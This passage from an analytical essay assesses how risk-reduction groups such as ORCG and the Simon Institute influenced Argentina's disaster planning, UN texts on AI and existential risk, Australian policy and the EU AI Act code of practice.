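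Torres and colleagues had claimed only a place in a technical commission's working manual, and that claim may well be true. The plan's theme on risk scenarios probably took over the commission's subject, and one of the theme's aims is to produce regular scenarios for decision-makers. An official who still has the manual could propose nuclear winter as one of these scenarios, but there is no sign that anyone has done so.

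The officials who drafted the plan may never have taken up the missing chapter, or they may have lost it when SINAGIR revised the text to fit the new government's restructuring of the state. Neither explanation is confirmed. The second would reflect better on ORCG, because it would mean that the proposal had persuaded people who then lost the power to act on it.

The plan also shows how a new subject can be added. SINAGIR set up its drought commission in 2022, in the middle of a three-year drought, after several agencies had worked together on the subject since at least 2014. ORCG had only one report, about a danger that Argentina has never experienced. Floods make up 60% of the country's disasters, according to a World Bank analysis that SINAGIR cites, so the planners had an obvious priority. Even the section on volcanoes, which covers ash that stays in the atmosphere, is mostly about alerts,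 evacuation and falling ash, and does not mention global harvest failures.

### Whether the UN and smaller countries matter

A group could influence governments and still have chosen the wrong place to work. One commenter doubted that AI needed the broad cooperation that the Simon Institute's plan depended on. If the United States, China and perhaps Britain avoided a reckless race, the commenter argued, that alone might leave the world in a decent position. In judging a group's choice of where to work, whether a danger comes from a few countries or many matters more than the general merits of the UN.

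Nuclear arms control supports the commenter's view, since the United States and Russia hold most of the weapons and can settle matters between themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention went through a disarmament conference in Geneva, but only after the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted identical drafts in 1971. Small countries could amend and join the agreement, but could not have produced it without the two powers. If a few companies in two countries continue to control frontier AI, a well-briefed diplomat from a third country may have just as little effect.

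However, the germ-weapons treaty began with a British proposal in 1968, when neither superpower had put one forward, which shows that a country can start a negotiation it lacks the power to finish. Latin America went further with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, since all five recognised nuclear powers eventually ratified a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Four other regions have since created nuclear-weapon-free zones of their own. The treaty's full effect took decades, and Cuba joined only in 2002, so a group that expected results within a two-year grant would have missed most of it.

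Smaller countries also have power through the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote. The majority was able to create the UN's AI panel and, despite American opposition, appoint its members, but it could not make companies open their models to the panel. The Simon Institute described the UN as "a source of symbolism with some agenda-setting and policy design power". If that is right, influencing the UN is worth something, but much less than having the same influence over a government that can regulate a leading AI developer.

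The commenter's argument is also weaker outside nuclear weapons and frontier AI, since high-containment laboratories and mail-order DNA are spread much more widely. Even for AI, the number of countries that matter may grow as older models become cheaper to match. Rules that countries agree on now could then apply to developers who do not yet exist.

ORCG's *Teoria de cambio* separates prevention from preparedness at home, which does not depend on what Washington and Beijing decide. For example, Argentina could store water or plan how to divert grain from cattle. This independence is the best reason to work with a government that has no frontier AI company and no nuclear weapons. But it justifies the work only if governments actually prepare, and Argentina's national plan contains no preparation for feeding people after a loss of sunlight.

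### How political settings shaped the results

Governments at the UN negotiate by consensus, and they can agree to describe a danger more easily than to accept a duty, because any duty burdens at least one of them. They therefore kept references to existential risk but not red lines for AI. The references may at least last, because diplomats can reuse them in later texts.

In Argentina, a small group could reach the responsible official within months, and she was willing to help, but a change of government could end that access. The first national plan ended in 2023, and SINAGIR presented its successor to the national council only in August 2025. According to Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional's *Resolución 334/2026* (2026), the security minister approved it on 14 April 2026, by which time a new Federal Emergency Agency was running the system. The number of technical commissions had fallen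 from 19 to 10, and the government had abolished the national emergency fund. The plan's expected result on investment for 2029 is only a financial structure that lets the country consider investing in risk reduction. Even if officials had kept ORCG's chapter, they would have struggled to pay for greenhouses against a nuclear winter when they had so little money even for floods.

Australia's government has a majority in the lower house, so a few ministers can decide a matter quickly once they agree. Their agreement was enough to create the institute, but an AI Act would have needed support that continued after the minister who proposed it had left the role. The election gave campaigners a deadline by which to demand answers, but it did not produce the hung parliament they had planned for.

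The EU is slower, and a proposal can fail in any of the three institutions that settle a text. Its advantage is that the resulting law binds every member state and can be changed only by further lawmaking. In its review of 2024, ORCG listed its part in drawing up the code of practice for general-purpose AI among the year's highlights. The AI Act and its code place more specific duties on frontier developers than any other texts these groups worked on, but a small group's contribution to them is also the hardest to identify. Many commenters on the code wanted similar things, and the experts who drafted it did not have to say whose suggestions had persuaded them.
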